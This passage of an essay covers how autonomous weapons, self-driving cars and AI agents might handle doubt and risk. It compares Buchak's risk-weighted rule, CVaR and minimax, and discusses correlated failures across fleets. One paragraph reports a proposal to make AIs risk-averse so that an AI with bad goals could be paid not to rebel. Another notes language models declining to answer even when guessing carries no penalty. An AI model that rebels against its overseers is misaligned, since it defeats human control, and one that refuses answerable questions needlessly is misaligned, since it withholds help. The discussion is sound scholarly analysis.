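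Military planners can fairly object that this understates the dangers of waiting. Many robots will be guarding people, such as the crew of a supply convoy, so waiting can put human lives at risk. Robots also cost money, and an army that loses one can't use it to protect anyone later, so commanders may want it to defend itself. And if enemies learn that a machine always waits when it can't identify a target with confidence, they will dress and move in ways that make them hard to identify, which was roughly the Pentagon's old argument against presuming civilian status. These objections justify some limit on waiting, but none of them justifies giving a robot the same licence to shoot in self-defence as a frightened soldier.

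A more serious difficulty is that a weapon holds fire only when its own confidence estimate is low. The miscalibrated weapon in the town with few fighters reports 95 per cent confidence, so it doesn't take a second look, even if it was designed to sacrifice itself. Arkin's argument shows what risks a robot could take with its own survival if its confidence estimates were accurate. Their accuracy depends on engineering, and the robot's lack of fear doesn't improve it.

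Even certainty that someone is a combatant is not always enough, because soldiers must not attack an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told NPR in a report carried by WGCU that current technology can't understand contextual signals as a human does, so the risk of misidentification is incredibly high.

The error rate also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of soldiers trying to surrender. Suppose a weapon recognises 90 per cent of surrenders and never mistakes a fighting soldier for a surrendering one. If 20 out of 1,000 soldiers are trying to surrender, it misses 2 of them and treats 982 soldiers as targets, an error rate of 0.2 per cent. If the army is collapsing and 300 are trying to surrender, it misses 30 and treats 730 as targets, so more than 4 per cent of its targets are people it may not attack.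 The weapon therefore wrongly targets more people when there is less military need for it. Waiting can help, since a surrendering soldier usually keeps his hands up, but an unconscious soldier gives no signal however long the weapon waits.

Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US soldier, about an Afghan girl who circled a sniper team while herding goats and radioed its position to the Taliban. The snipers may have been legally entitled to shoot her, but they didn't because they thought it would be wrong. They had no serious doubt about what she was doing, so a weapon that fired whenever it was sufficiently likely that a person was participating in hostilities would have shot her.

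### Human judgement and the talks in Geneva

US policy has relied on human judgement rather than a required probability. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each target, and may instead exercise judgement earlier by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or request an operator's input.

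Choosing the place and time also sets the base rate. An officer who confines a weapon to a stretch of open sea where nearly every vessel of a certain type is a warship may improve its reliability more than years of work on the classifier would. Sending the same weapon into a market town could ruin that reliability. A human check on each target helps only if the person has time, independent information and real freedom to refuse. Otherwise it resembles the 20-second check that Abraham's source described.

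Many governments want binding international rules on autonomous weapons. The Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, didn't agree to negotiate any. Anews reports that the conference gave a group of governmental experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the existing law of war applies to these weapons. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding. Human Rights Watch and other groups had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU.

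A treaty might not set a figure for how sure a weapon must be, since delegates in the 1970s couldn't agree on one for human soldiers. It could still require calibration tests under the conditions of use, or ban sending a weapon where nobody can estimate the share of civilians. Such measures would make any figure meaningful. For now the doubt rule applies to autonomous weapons as it does to soldiers, and each state that builds or buys such weapons has to set its own cut-off for "doubt".

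## Risk aversion and the ways to measure it

A cut-off for doubt limits a machine's chance of attacking the wrong person, but it doesn't determine how the machine should choose between two permitted acts when one has a wider spread of possible results. Thoma examines that choice in two cases where the options are otherwise morally equal.

In the rescue case, a machine can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody, so it saves 1.5 people on average.

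In the driving case, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a car coming up fast from behind will crash into it, killing the two people in the other car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the self-driving car stays in its lane and 0.002 if it changes lanes. Its passenger is safe either way.

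A risk-neutral machine gambles on saving three people and changes lanes. Thoma expects that many people, even with time to reflect, would save the one person and stay in lane, and she finds neither choice irrational or immoral. Risk neutrality would require the rescue gamble even if the chance of saving three fell to 34 per cent, for an average of 1.02 lives. (A designer who settles thousands of such choices at once has reasons that a single chooser lacks, but here each choice stands alone.)

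### Two reasons to prefer a sure thing

People may prefer a sure thing, such as a certain £100, to a gamble because extra units do them less good or because they are purely risk-averse. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak says that pure risk aversion concerns features of the whole gamble, such as how bad its worst result is, rather than the value of any single result.

Diminishing value is a poor explanation of ordinary caution. Suppose someone always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they are. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if diminishing value is their only reason, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, which hardly anyone would do.

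This explanation works even less well in the rescue case, because the third person saved matters as much as the first. If it is reasonable there to save one person for certain, the reason has to be pure risk aversion.

### Three rules for a cautious machine

Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), starts from an act's worst result and adds each possible improvement, discounted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the results have utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from worst to best, and P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, the score is

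REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The risk function r never falls as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50 per cent chance counts for only a quarter of its size. Any risk function that gets steeper as p rises, as p² does, makes the chooser risk-averse.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, applies the rule to someone choosing between a start-up and a dull, stable job with a utility of 4. The start-up might fail (utility 1, probability 0.2), do moderately well (4, 0.5), do very well (6, 0.29) or succeed amazingly (7, 0.01). Its expected utility is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, slightly higher than the stable job's. Squaring the probabilities in this sum lowers the start-up's score to 3.10, well below the stable job's 4.

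Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over the worst stated share of cases, called the tail. For a tail of size α,

CVaR = (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …) / α

where the sum starts from the worst result and stops once the probabilities add up to α. If the last result would take the total past α, only the part that fits counts.

The minimax rule, which the doctor Harry could fall back on, scores each act by its worst result, u₁.

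The table applies these rules to Thoma's cases, counting each life saved as 1 and each death as −1.

| Rule | Sure rescue v. gamble | Choice | Staying v. changing lanes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 v. 1.5 | Gamble | −0.003 v. −0.002 | Change |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 1 v. 0.75 | Sure rescue | −0.0060 v. −0.0040 | Change |
| REU, r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) | 1 v. 0.88 | Sure rescue | −0.055 v. −0.063 | Stay |
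| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 v. 0 | Sure rescue | −0.3 v. −0.2 | Change |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 v. 0 | Sure rescue | −1 v. −2 | Stay |
| Minimax | 1 v. 0 | Sure rescue | −1 v. −2 | Stay |

The squared function favours the sure rescue, but it still favours changing lanes, which puts two people at risk. Staying in lane scores −1 + 0.997² × 1 = −0.0060, and changing scores −2 + 0.999² × 2 = −0.0040. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of any small risk, and because it does this to both options, changing lanes still scores higher. A power high enough to reverse the order, somewhere above p⁴⁸⁰, would make the rescue machine too cautious, because it would then save one person for certain rather than take a 99 per cent chance of saving 100.

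The function 1 − √(1 − p) instead replaces the probability of the worst result with its square root, so a risk of 0.1 per cent counts as 3.2 per cent and a risk of 0.3 per cent counts as 5.5 per cent. The smaller risk grows by a larger factor, and the car stays in lane. With a power of 0.6 in place of the square root, the machine gambles on saving three people but stays in lane.

Under CVaR, the car stays in its lane if the tail is smaller than 0.2 per cent and changes lanes if it is larger. At 0.2 per cent the average deaths are equal, because in those worst cases staying always kills one person and changing kills two people half the time. The rescue choice flips only when the tail reaches 75 per cent. Asking for a "risk-averse" car therefore doesn't determine what the car will do, because somebody also has to choose a risk function or the size of a tail.

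CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, so with a 1 per cent tail the rescue machine would rank a 50 per cent and a 98 per cent chance of saving three people equally. It would save one person for certain rather than take a 98 per cent chance of saving a thousand. Minimax ignores probability, so it would keep the car in lane even if staying was almost sure to kill the pedestrian and changing carried a one-in-a-billion risk of something worse. Buchak's rule avoids both faults if r always rises with p, because raising the chance of a good result then always improves the score.

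Minimax and CVaR are both special cases of Buchak's rule. In minimax, r(p) = 0 for every probability p below 1. In CVaR, r(p) is 0 until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1. A designer can therefore choose among these rules by choosing r.

### Buchak's case and the sure-thing objection

Expected utility theory lets people value outcomes as they like and follow their own evidence about probabilities. Buchak thinks choosing the means to an end requires one more judgement, about how willing to be to give up a guarantee of something fairly good for a chance of something better. Two people can agree on every value and probability and still reasonably disagree about this. Expected utility theory assumes there is one correct answer, which is to care only about the average.

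Her best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. He used sums of money, but a similar pattern can arise with lives.

| Lives saved | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Plan B** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Plan C** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Plan D** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the money version, most people choose the equivalents of A over B and D over C. Plan A offers a guarantee, whereas C and D would each probably save nobody. No assignment of utilities can justify both choices, because A and B have the same result in the 89 per cent column, as do C and D, and without that column the two choices are identical. But a machine that counts every life equally and uses r(p) = p² makes both popular choices. It scores A at 1 and B at 0.990, and D at 0.020 and C at 0.012.

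This machine violates the sure-thing principle, as Ronnie did with his revolver. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, explains that if two acts have the same results whenever E is true, the principle requires the choice between them to depend only on what happens when E is false. Buchak denies that this is self-evident. The 89 per cent column determines whether plan A offers a guarantee, and she thinks people can reasonably care about that. She compares it to taking $20 from one person to give $10 to another, which might seem fair only if the person who pays is better off. Leonard Savage's authority doesn't settle the matter either, because although his axioms made the principle famous, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that he introduced it only as an informal motivation.

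A more practical objection is that violating the principle can make a machine avoid free information. Suppose plan B also brings an extra benefit worth a thousandth of a life, and the machine still prefers A. Now suppose a free test would reveal whether the 89 per cent column is the true one. If it is, B is better by the extra benefit. If it isn't, B has a 10/11 chance of saving two people and scores about 1.65, against 1 for A. The machine would therefore choose B whatever the test showed, but it prefers A now, so it has a reason to refuse the test. Under Barrington's rounding rule, a weapon had a similar reason to leave a sensor switched off.

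The reply in Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* depends on how choosers treat their own later choices. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what it will later prefer and plans around that, so it refuses the test. Briggs objects that taking the test and choosing A anyway was a better strategy. This objection has most force when the test comes with a small reward. Buchak answers that a chooser who can't bind its later self doesn't really have that option. A "resolute" chooser does have it, because it settles on A at the start and sticks to A after the test, so nobody can exploit it.

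People often find it hard to be resolute, but a designer can program a machine to stick to its plan. The machine must then sometimes carry out a plan that now scores far below the alternative under its own rule. A supervisor who arrived after the test might see it save one person when it had a 91 per cent chance of saving two, and would reasonably suspect a fault.

Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue in *No escape from Allais* that Buchak's theory applies only in a "grand world", where outcomes include everything the chooser cares about, and that it does not easily produce the Allais choices there. A rescue is not a grand-world outcome, because the person may still die in hospital. If everyone rescued has an independent 10 per cent chance of dying later, the squared function gives A a score of 0.810 and B a score of 0.817, so A is no longer preferred. A machine's level of caution may therefore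 depend on how far ahead its engineers chose to model.

### Lazar's alternative

Lazar would put any attitude to risk into the utilities. He objects that Buchak's rule applies one fixed risk function in every case, while he expects the right adjustment to depend on the outcomes at stake. If it does, it is simpler to change the utilities of those outcomes and leave the probabilities unchanged. He still considers Buchak's rule the most promising alternative to his own view.

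To take the sure rescue in Thoma's first case, the machine would have to score saving three people as less than twice as good as saving one. To stay in lane in her second, the car would have to score two deaths as more than three times as bad as one. As with the coin and the die, these scores would misstate the values of a designer who counts every life equally.

Richard Pettigrew has a more systematic method, which Buchak discusses in her reply. He scores an outcome partly by the gamble it belongs to. With the squared function, saving three people would count as 3 if it was certain but only 1.5 if it came from a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of success. This method leads to the same choices as Buchak's rule. But an engineer who inspected the scores could find the worst outcome rated above the best. In one example, the worst outcome has a utility of 3 and gets a score of 5.1, while the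 best has a utility of 6 and gets 2.4.

A separate risk function also has drawbacks. Buchak admits that her scores aren't estimates of how well an act will turn out. With the squared function, a fair coin flip for 0 or 100 scores 25, although its average outcome is 50. Engineers must therefore check that the probabilities are calibrated before applying the risk function. Briggs adds that the rule makes it hard to value the parts of a gamble separately, since the value of each part depends on the rest.

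Even so, these costs seem worth paying to keep the value of lives separate from the degree of caution.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a reluctance to rely on unknown probabilities. It differs from risk aversion, which can arise even when the chooser knows all the probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this, because if red has less than an even chance there, black has more.

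One rule for such cases gives the machine a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The machine works out an act's expected value for every probability in the range and scores the act by the lowest result. Suppose the self-driving car has a figure of 0.3 per cent for the risk of staying in lane, but only a range of 0.05 to 0.2 per cent for the risk of the other crash. Changing lanes then causes between 0.001 and 0.004 expected deaths. Under the rule, the car uses 0.004 and stays in lane. A car that used the midpoint would calculate 0.0025 expected deaths and change lanes. Both cars are risk-neutral and differ only in how they treat missing information.

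Buchak's rule assumes definite probabilities. Buchak explains that a related theory by the economists David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa covers choosers who lack them, a condition called ambiguity. Engineers need to know whether they are dealing with risk or ambiguity, because more data can narrow a range of probabilities but can't remove the risk from a fair coin toss. If nobody knows what share of a town's residents are fighters, for example, a weapon's operators can reduce the ambiguity by finding out who lives there, but not by changing the weapon's risk function.

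### When doing nothing is the bigger gamble

Inaction can be risky even when it seems cautious, as when a weapon holds fire or a medical system withholds treatment. Lazar opens *Duty and Doubt* with a gardener whose plant is wilting, which could mean too much water or too little. Treating the wrong problem would kill the plant faster, but it would also die if the gardener did nothing.

The simple cases of the weapon and the drug hid this problem because inaction had a fixed score of 0. Fixing that score makes no difference to a risk-neutral machine, whose choice depends only on how much better or worse the act makes things in each state. A risk-averse machine's choice also depends on how bad each state would be if it did nothing.

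The drug's benefit is three times its possible harm, so a risk-neutral system gives it to any patient with more than a 25 per cent chance of having the disease. If withholding it scores a certain 0, the squared function raises that threshold to 50 per cent. If untreated disease instead scores −3, a needless dose −1 and every other outcome 0, the drug does as much good and harm as before, and the risk-neutral threshold is still 25 per cent. But the squared function now lowers the threshold to about 18 per cent, because the worst possible result is leaving a sick patient untreated.

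The same reasoning is much more dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a bomber will kill 100 people unless the weapon fires, and that killing an innocent person counts as one death while killing a bomber counts as none. A risk-neutral weapon fires at anyone with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being a bomber. A weapon that uses CVaR with a 1 per cent tail fires when the chance is above 1 in 10,000. Minimax fires at anyone who could conceivably be a bomber.

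In this case, risk aversion makes the weapon about 100 times readier to kill someone who is almost certainly innocent. Haque's minimum standard, which requires a reasonable belief that the target is a combatant, would forbid nearly all of these shots. A designer who wants to protect civilians therefore can't rely on risk aversion in place of a constraint.

### Risk aversion in current AI agents

Recent work on AI agents uses "risk-averse" in several senses. In Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a risk-averse agent dislikes bets with high variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. But variance also increases when results might be unusually good. Suppose one plan saves a person for certain, and another saves the same person and has an even chance of saving two more. The second plan can't do worse, but an agent that penalizes variance heavily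 enough would reject it.

Test questions can also leave it unclear which option is cautious. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes a scenario in which an assistant must either answer from shaky information or spend time checking. Which choice is cautious depends on whether the worst result would be a wrong answer or a delay. The same problem arises when a medical system must decide whether to wait for a blood test.

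Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses "risk-averse" to describe AIs that place diminishing value on extra resources. Making AIs risk-averse is meant to guard against the possibility that they turn out to have bad goals. A risk-averse AI with bad goals would prefer a likely, modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion, so people could often pay it not to rebel.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train this attitude into four language models. They note that "risk-averse" could mean almost anything, so they specified a utility curve, u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars. An agent with this curve values a coin flip for $100 at about $38 and would take a sure $70 over a coin flip for a billion dollars, the kind of result Rabin's theorem predicts. That helps if the aim is to pay an AI a small sum not to rebel. But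 if a rescue machine's curve flattened as quickly over lives saved, the machine would place almost no value on saving additional people once the number was large.

With larger losses, the same curve comes close to minimax. In one test question, an agent that followed the curve exactly would pay $69,000 to avoid a gamble with an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000 and a 14 per cent chance of losing $70,000.

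The training made the models substantially more risk-averse about money. In the two Gemma models, where the effect was clearest, it carried over strongly to choices about computing time but more weakly to choices about saving lives. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also came to favor immediate rewards more, an unintended effect. These results give little reason to expect that caution learned with money will produce the right degree of caution in a hospital.

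Some of the caution in language models fits none of the rules above. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) describes models that sometimes declined to answer even when a correct answer earned a point and a wrong one carried no penalty, and no risk function can justify declining under those terms.

Mikaelson and colleagues gave newer models lotteries in which the risky option always had even odds, so they didn't test how the models treat rare disasters. A machine with the squared function would look clearly cautious in such a test, yet it would change lanes just as a risk-neutral car does. Mikaelson and colleagues call for tests with very unlikely but extreme outcomes. They also didn't try to separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it placed on extra tokens, so a low valuation of a gamble could reflect either.

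The layout of the questions also affected some answers. Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble, which was worth 10 tokens on average, about 1.5 tokens differently depending on whether the choices appeared together or one at a time. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 showed no such shift. A medical system with this weakness could give two identical patients different treatment because their forms presented the options differently.

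## Whose attitude to risk a machine should follow

In Thoma's two cases, a cautious machine saves one person for certain and stays in its lane, while a risk-neutral machine takes a chance on saving three and changes lanes. If both choices are reasonable, a designer needs a further reason to build one machine rather than the other. Thoma looks for one by asking whom the machine is deciding for. She calls a machine that decides on behalf of some human or group a moral proxy. A self-driving car might be a proxy for its owner, who would otherwise be driving, for the company that designed it, or for the regulator that approved it. She calls the problem of choosing among them the moral proxy problem.

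The choice matters because these people face different decisions. An owner may face a situation like the lane change once, if at all. A designer decides how every car of that model will handle such situations, which may arise many thousands of times. Thoma argues that a proxy for the owner may reasonably be risk-averse, but a proxy for the designer or regulator should be risk-neutral.

### What repetition does to a gamble

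Rethink Priorities gives the example of a coin toss that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss, although it is worth $125 on average. (Rethink Priorities mistakenly gives the average as $250.) Many more people would accept 100 tosses than one. The chance of losing money is 50 per cent on one toss, but only about 7 per cent over 100.

Thoma applies this reasoning to lives. Suppose a designer has to choose one policy for 100 separate rescues. Always taking the sure rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the gambles succeed. Thoma puts the chance of that below 0.5 per cent. It is about 0.04 per cent, which makes her case stronger.

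In her other example, a designer decides 100,000 lane choices. Staying in lane every time would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes every time would kill 200. Changing lanes has about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250 people, and staying in lane has about a 0.14 per cent chance of killing fewer than 250. Thoma puts the second figure at less than 0.1 per cent, but the error doesn't affect her argument. If the accidents are independent, the chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying is roughly 1 in 10,000.

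Even a risk-averse designer could find this persuasive. Under Buchak's rule with the squared function, one gamble scores 0.75 and the sure rescue scores 1. But if the designer applies the same function to the total from 100 rescues, always gambling scores about 142 and always choosing the sure rescue scores 100. Someone who is cautious about the total will therefore act almost as if they were risk-neutral about each rescue.

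The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1963 that refusing one gamble while accepting a long series of them is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Thoma replies that neither the owner nor the designer is inconsistent, because the owner faces one choice and prefers the safe option, while the designer faces the whole series and prefers the gambles. She also accepts that an individual who very often makes the same kind of risky choice has the same reason as the designer to be risk-neutral.

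### When all the machines share a fault

Thoma's figures assume that each rescue succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is doubtful when copies of one program choose all the rescues. Suppose the program consistently overrates its teams, estimating a 50 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 30 per cent. Gambling then saves only 90 people per 100 rescues on average. Or suppose the cars underestimate the speed of traffic coming up behind, so that the true risk of a crash is 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1. Changing lanes then kills 400 people on average, compared with 300 for staying. Repeating the choice makes these bad totals more certain instead of protecting against the error.

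Before release, nobody knows whether the program has such a fault, and this makes the results of the gambles correlated. The following calculation is original, not Thoma's, and it relies on a normal approximation. Let the correlation between any two rescues be 0.1. This is the correlation that results if all the rescues share one true success rate, which the designer knows only to within about 16 percentage points either side of 50 (one standard deviation). The variance in the number of successes is then

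100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 272.5

instead of 25. The standard deviation of the number of people saved rises from 15 to about 50.

| Result over 100 rescues | Always the sure rescue | Always gamble, independent | Always gamble, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number saved | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Chance of saving fewer than 100 | 0 | 0.04% | 16% |
| Score under the squared function | 100 | 142 | 122 |
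| CVaR, worst 1% | 100 | 110 | About 20 |

Adding more rescues barely reduces the chance that gambling does worse. With a million rescues it is still about 15 per cent, because any number of rescues with this correlation spreads the risk no more than ten independent ones would.

The average is still 150, so a risk-neutral designer keeps gambling, and so does a mildly cautious one who uses the squared function. A designer who looks at the worst 1 per cent of cases switches to the sure rescue. The figure of 20 is rough, because a normal approximation is poor so far into the tail, but the true value would have to be very different to change the choice. Thoma argued for risk neutrality because it is almost certain to do better in the aggregate. That is no longer true when the machines share a fault, so a designer who still wants risk neutrality has to argue that the average matters more than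 the danger of a very bad total.

Shared faults are common in practice. In May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that could slow down for a flooded road and then drive into it. Regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. By 30 November the fleet had grown, and Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

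Cars with the same defect fail together only when something triggers it in many of them at once. A flooding defect does harm only where a car meets a flood, and the car in the April incident that led to the recall was empty. Widespread power cuts in San Francisco the previous December, by contrast, left robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

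Researchers have measured correlated errors more directly in language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model, which made ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single agent. But these agents were answering the same questions, whereas 100 rescue decisions concern 100 different accidents, so their correlation is probably much lower. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that two models may fail together simply because a question is hard, so the measured correlation depends on the baseline. The 0.1 in the table is therefore only an illustration. To get a real figure, a designer would have to test whether the program's errors cluster, for instance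 in heavy rain or after a particular update.

Human drivers make many mistakes, but their mistakes vary. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Something similar could happen with cars if every owner sensibly bought the same excellent software.

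### Responsibility, neutrality and control

Thoma gives arguments for both answers to the moral proxy problem and doesn't choose between them. One argument for following the user's attitude to risk is that if we blame owners for what their cars do, it seems unfair to give the cars a policy that the owners had no say in and that makes sense only across a whole fleet. Owners are also closer to the harm than designers are, because they decide to use the machine, may be inside it when it crashes, and have to live with the memory.

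This depends on blaming owners, which isn't inevitable. Waymo owns its whole fleet, and a passenger who hails one of its cars is about as responsible for its lane changes as a bus passenger is for the bus's.

Thoma's other argument for following the user's attitude to risk is liberal neutrality, the idea that governments and powerful companies shouldn't impose one view where reasonable people disagree. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so perhaps each should decide for themselves. This works well for an assistant that invests its user's savings, but much less well for a car, because the owner would be deciding how much danger other people face. Thoma notes that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs.

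Designers, however, decide thousands of cases at once, and to build a risk-averse proxy for each owner they would have to disregard deaths they can predict. Thoma also cites an argument from Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin about moral luck. Two people may own identical cars and use them identically, but only one of the cars ever meets a stumbling pedestrian. It seems unfair to hold that owner responsible and not the other, and Thoma thinks this gives some support to holding the company responsible instead.

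The argument from control seems the best of these. A company that knows its cautious cars will kill about 100 more people can't excuse itself by saying that many drivers would have done the same. But control doesn't settle which attitude to build in, since a designer could use it to follow the users' wishes as closely as possible. A drawback is that a few companies or a government would make choices that millions of people used to make separately. Rethink Priorities points out that voters can remove a president who takes too many risks but have no such power over the makers of AI agents.

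Thoma argues that a machine cannot be a proxy for both sides at once, because designers must decide whether to consider one choice or the whole series before they can work out what to do. In a shorter account of the problem, Thoma says the answer may still differ from one use to another.

### What the people at risk could complain of

A deontologist will object that a good long-run total doesn't justify an act to the person it harms. Suppose the rescue centre gambles and the person at the first accident dies, although a team could certainly have saved them. That person gains nothing from the policy saving, on average, 50 more people over 100 rescues. When people gamble with their own money, the same person stands to win or lose. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts that the loser's own chance of winning is what justifies such trade-offs to them, and that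 this justification is missing when the winners and losers are different people.

One reply is to consider what people would want before they knew which accident they would be in. Four lives are at stake in each rescue. The sure rescue saves one of the four, so each person has a 25 per cent chance of living, and the gamble raises this to 37.5 per cent. Even a risk-averse person has no reason to prefer the lower chance, because each person either lives or dies, and no risk function ranks a smaller chance of living above a larger one. The same reasoning applies to the lane change, where someone equally likely to be any of the three people in danger has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying if the car stays in lane and about 0.067 per cent if it changes.

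So the caution in Thoma's cases belongs to the person choosing, who would hate to save nobody or to kill two people at once, rather than to the people in danger. Thoma doesn't draw this conclusion, but it is a good reason not to let a machine's owner set its attitude to risk when the danger falls on strangers.

The deontologist can answer that people do not stay ignorant. By the time the rescue centre decides, a particular person is trapped at the first accident. That person loses a certain rescue if the centre gambles, whereas each person at the second accident loses only a 50 per cent chance of rescue if it doesn't. Contractualists hold that a rule must be justifiable to each person separately, and some of them would compare these individual losses and choose the sure rescue. Repeating the choice 100 times doesn't weaken the complaint against gambling, because each of the 100 people who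 lose a certain rescue can make it.

This concern for individuals differs from risk aversion, although both support the same choice in the rescue. In the lane-change case, the pedestrian faces a 0.3 per cent risk if the car stays in lane, while the people in the other car face only 0.1 per cent each if it changes. Concern for individuals favours changing lanes because the pedestrian has the strongest individual complaint, but a risk-averse driver would stay. The strongest complaint is not always decisive. The three people at the second accident also have their lives at stake, so a deontologist who lets comparable claims add up can accept the gamble. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a further disagreement among contractualists about whether people are owed a justification for the risks they faced beforehand or for what happened to them in the end.

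### Buchak's rule for choosing on behalf of others

A reader of Thoma's shorter account raised a different problem. If a user could reasonably choose either option, an instruction to decide as the user would doesn't determine which one the machine should choose.

Buchak's Risk Principle tells anyone choosing for another person to follow that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise to adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and a pulled muscle mildly painful. Buchak thinks you may choose heat for yourself but should choose ice for him.

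She gives no numbers, but we could score intense pain 0, moderate pain 3, mild pain 5 and relief 10. If a spasm is as likely as not, heat averages 5 and ice averages 4, so a risk-neutral helper applies heat. If the squared function represents the most cautious reasonable attitude, heat scores 2.5 and ice scores 3.5, so the helper applies ice. The confidence in a spasm that the helper must exceed before applying heat rises from 42 to 58 per cent.

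Buchak's reason is that a person who ends up badly off is owed a stronger justification than one who ends up fairly well off. If the acquaintance is in intense pain, telling him "it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible. She contrasts this with buying him ice cream, where it would help to know that most people prefer chocolate. Knowing that most people would take a gamble doesn't permit you to take it for him if a sizeable minority would refuse.

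Thoma calls the principle attractive for designers who don't know their users' attitudes to risk, but following it could be expensive. A financial assistant that applied the squared function to each coin toss separately would refuse them all. Over 100 tosses, its user would give up $12,500 on average to avoid a 7 per cent chance of ending up behind. In the rescue case, the effect depends on how the designer applies the rule. If the rescue centre applies it to the number of people saved in each rescue, it saves 50 fewer people per 100 rescues than it would by gambling. But Buchak's principle is about choosing for an individual, and someone who might be at either accident has a better chance of living if the centre gambles. It seems more faithful to apply the principle to that person's prospects, in which case the centre gambles and no lives are given up.

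Rethink Priorities doubts the principle's assumption that losing what one has matters more than missing a gain. A client whose adviser is too cautious also loses something, the chance of a much better retirement. Assuming that this loss matters less than losing money the client already has presupposes the risk aversion that the principle was supposed to justify. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports a related objection from a philosopher named Hecht, who thinks one may gamble on someone's behalf when the gamble could lift them to a minimally decent life. An assistant managing the money of someone who can't afford food might reasonably take such a gamble.

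The principle also leaves the designer to decide which attitudes to risk are reasonable. Buchak says only that some clearly are and that others, such as never leaving the house for fear of a car accident, clearly aren't. Since the most cautious reasonable attitude becomes the default for everyone, a small change in what the designer counts as reasonable could change how the machine treats millions of users.

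Respecting everyone's caution can also guarantee a worse total. Suppose one software update will cost exactly one of 100 users $10,000, but nobody knows which, and another will cost every user $150. Under the squared function, a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 is as bad as a certain loss of $199, so every user prefers the second update. Following that preference costs them $15,000 in total instead of $10,000. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites several proofs that conflicts of this kind are hard to avoid.

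This is less clearly a fault. As a group, people who buy insurance pay in more than they get back, but few of us think that makes insurance a mistake. A worse total is a much stronger objection when the extra losses fall on people who never wanted the security. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel raises a sharper objection to how Buchak extends her approach from individuals to whole societies. He argues that it sometimes recommends choices that guarantee a worse distribution of benefits, and sometimes ones that go against what every rational individual prefers.

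### Settings that users can change

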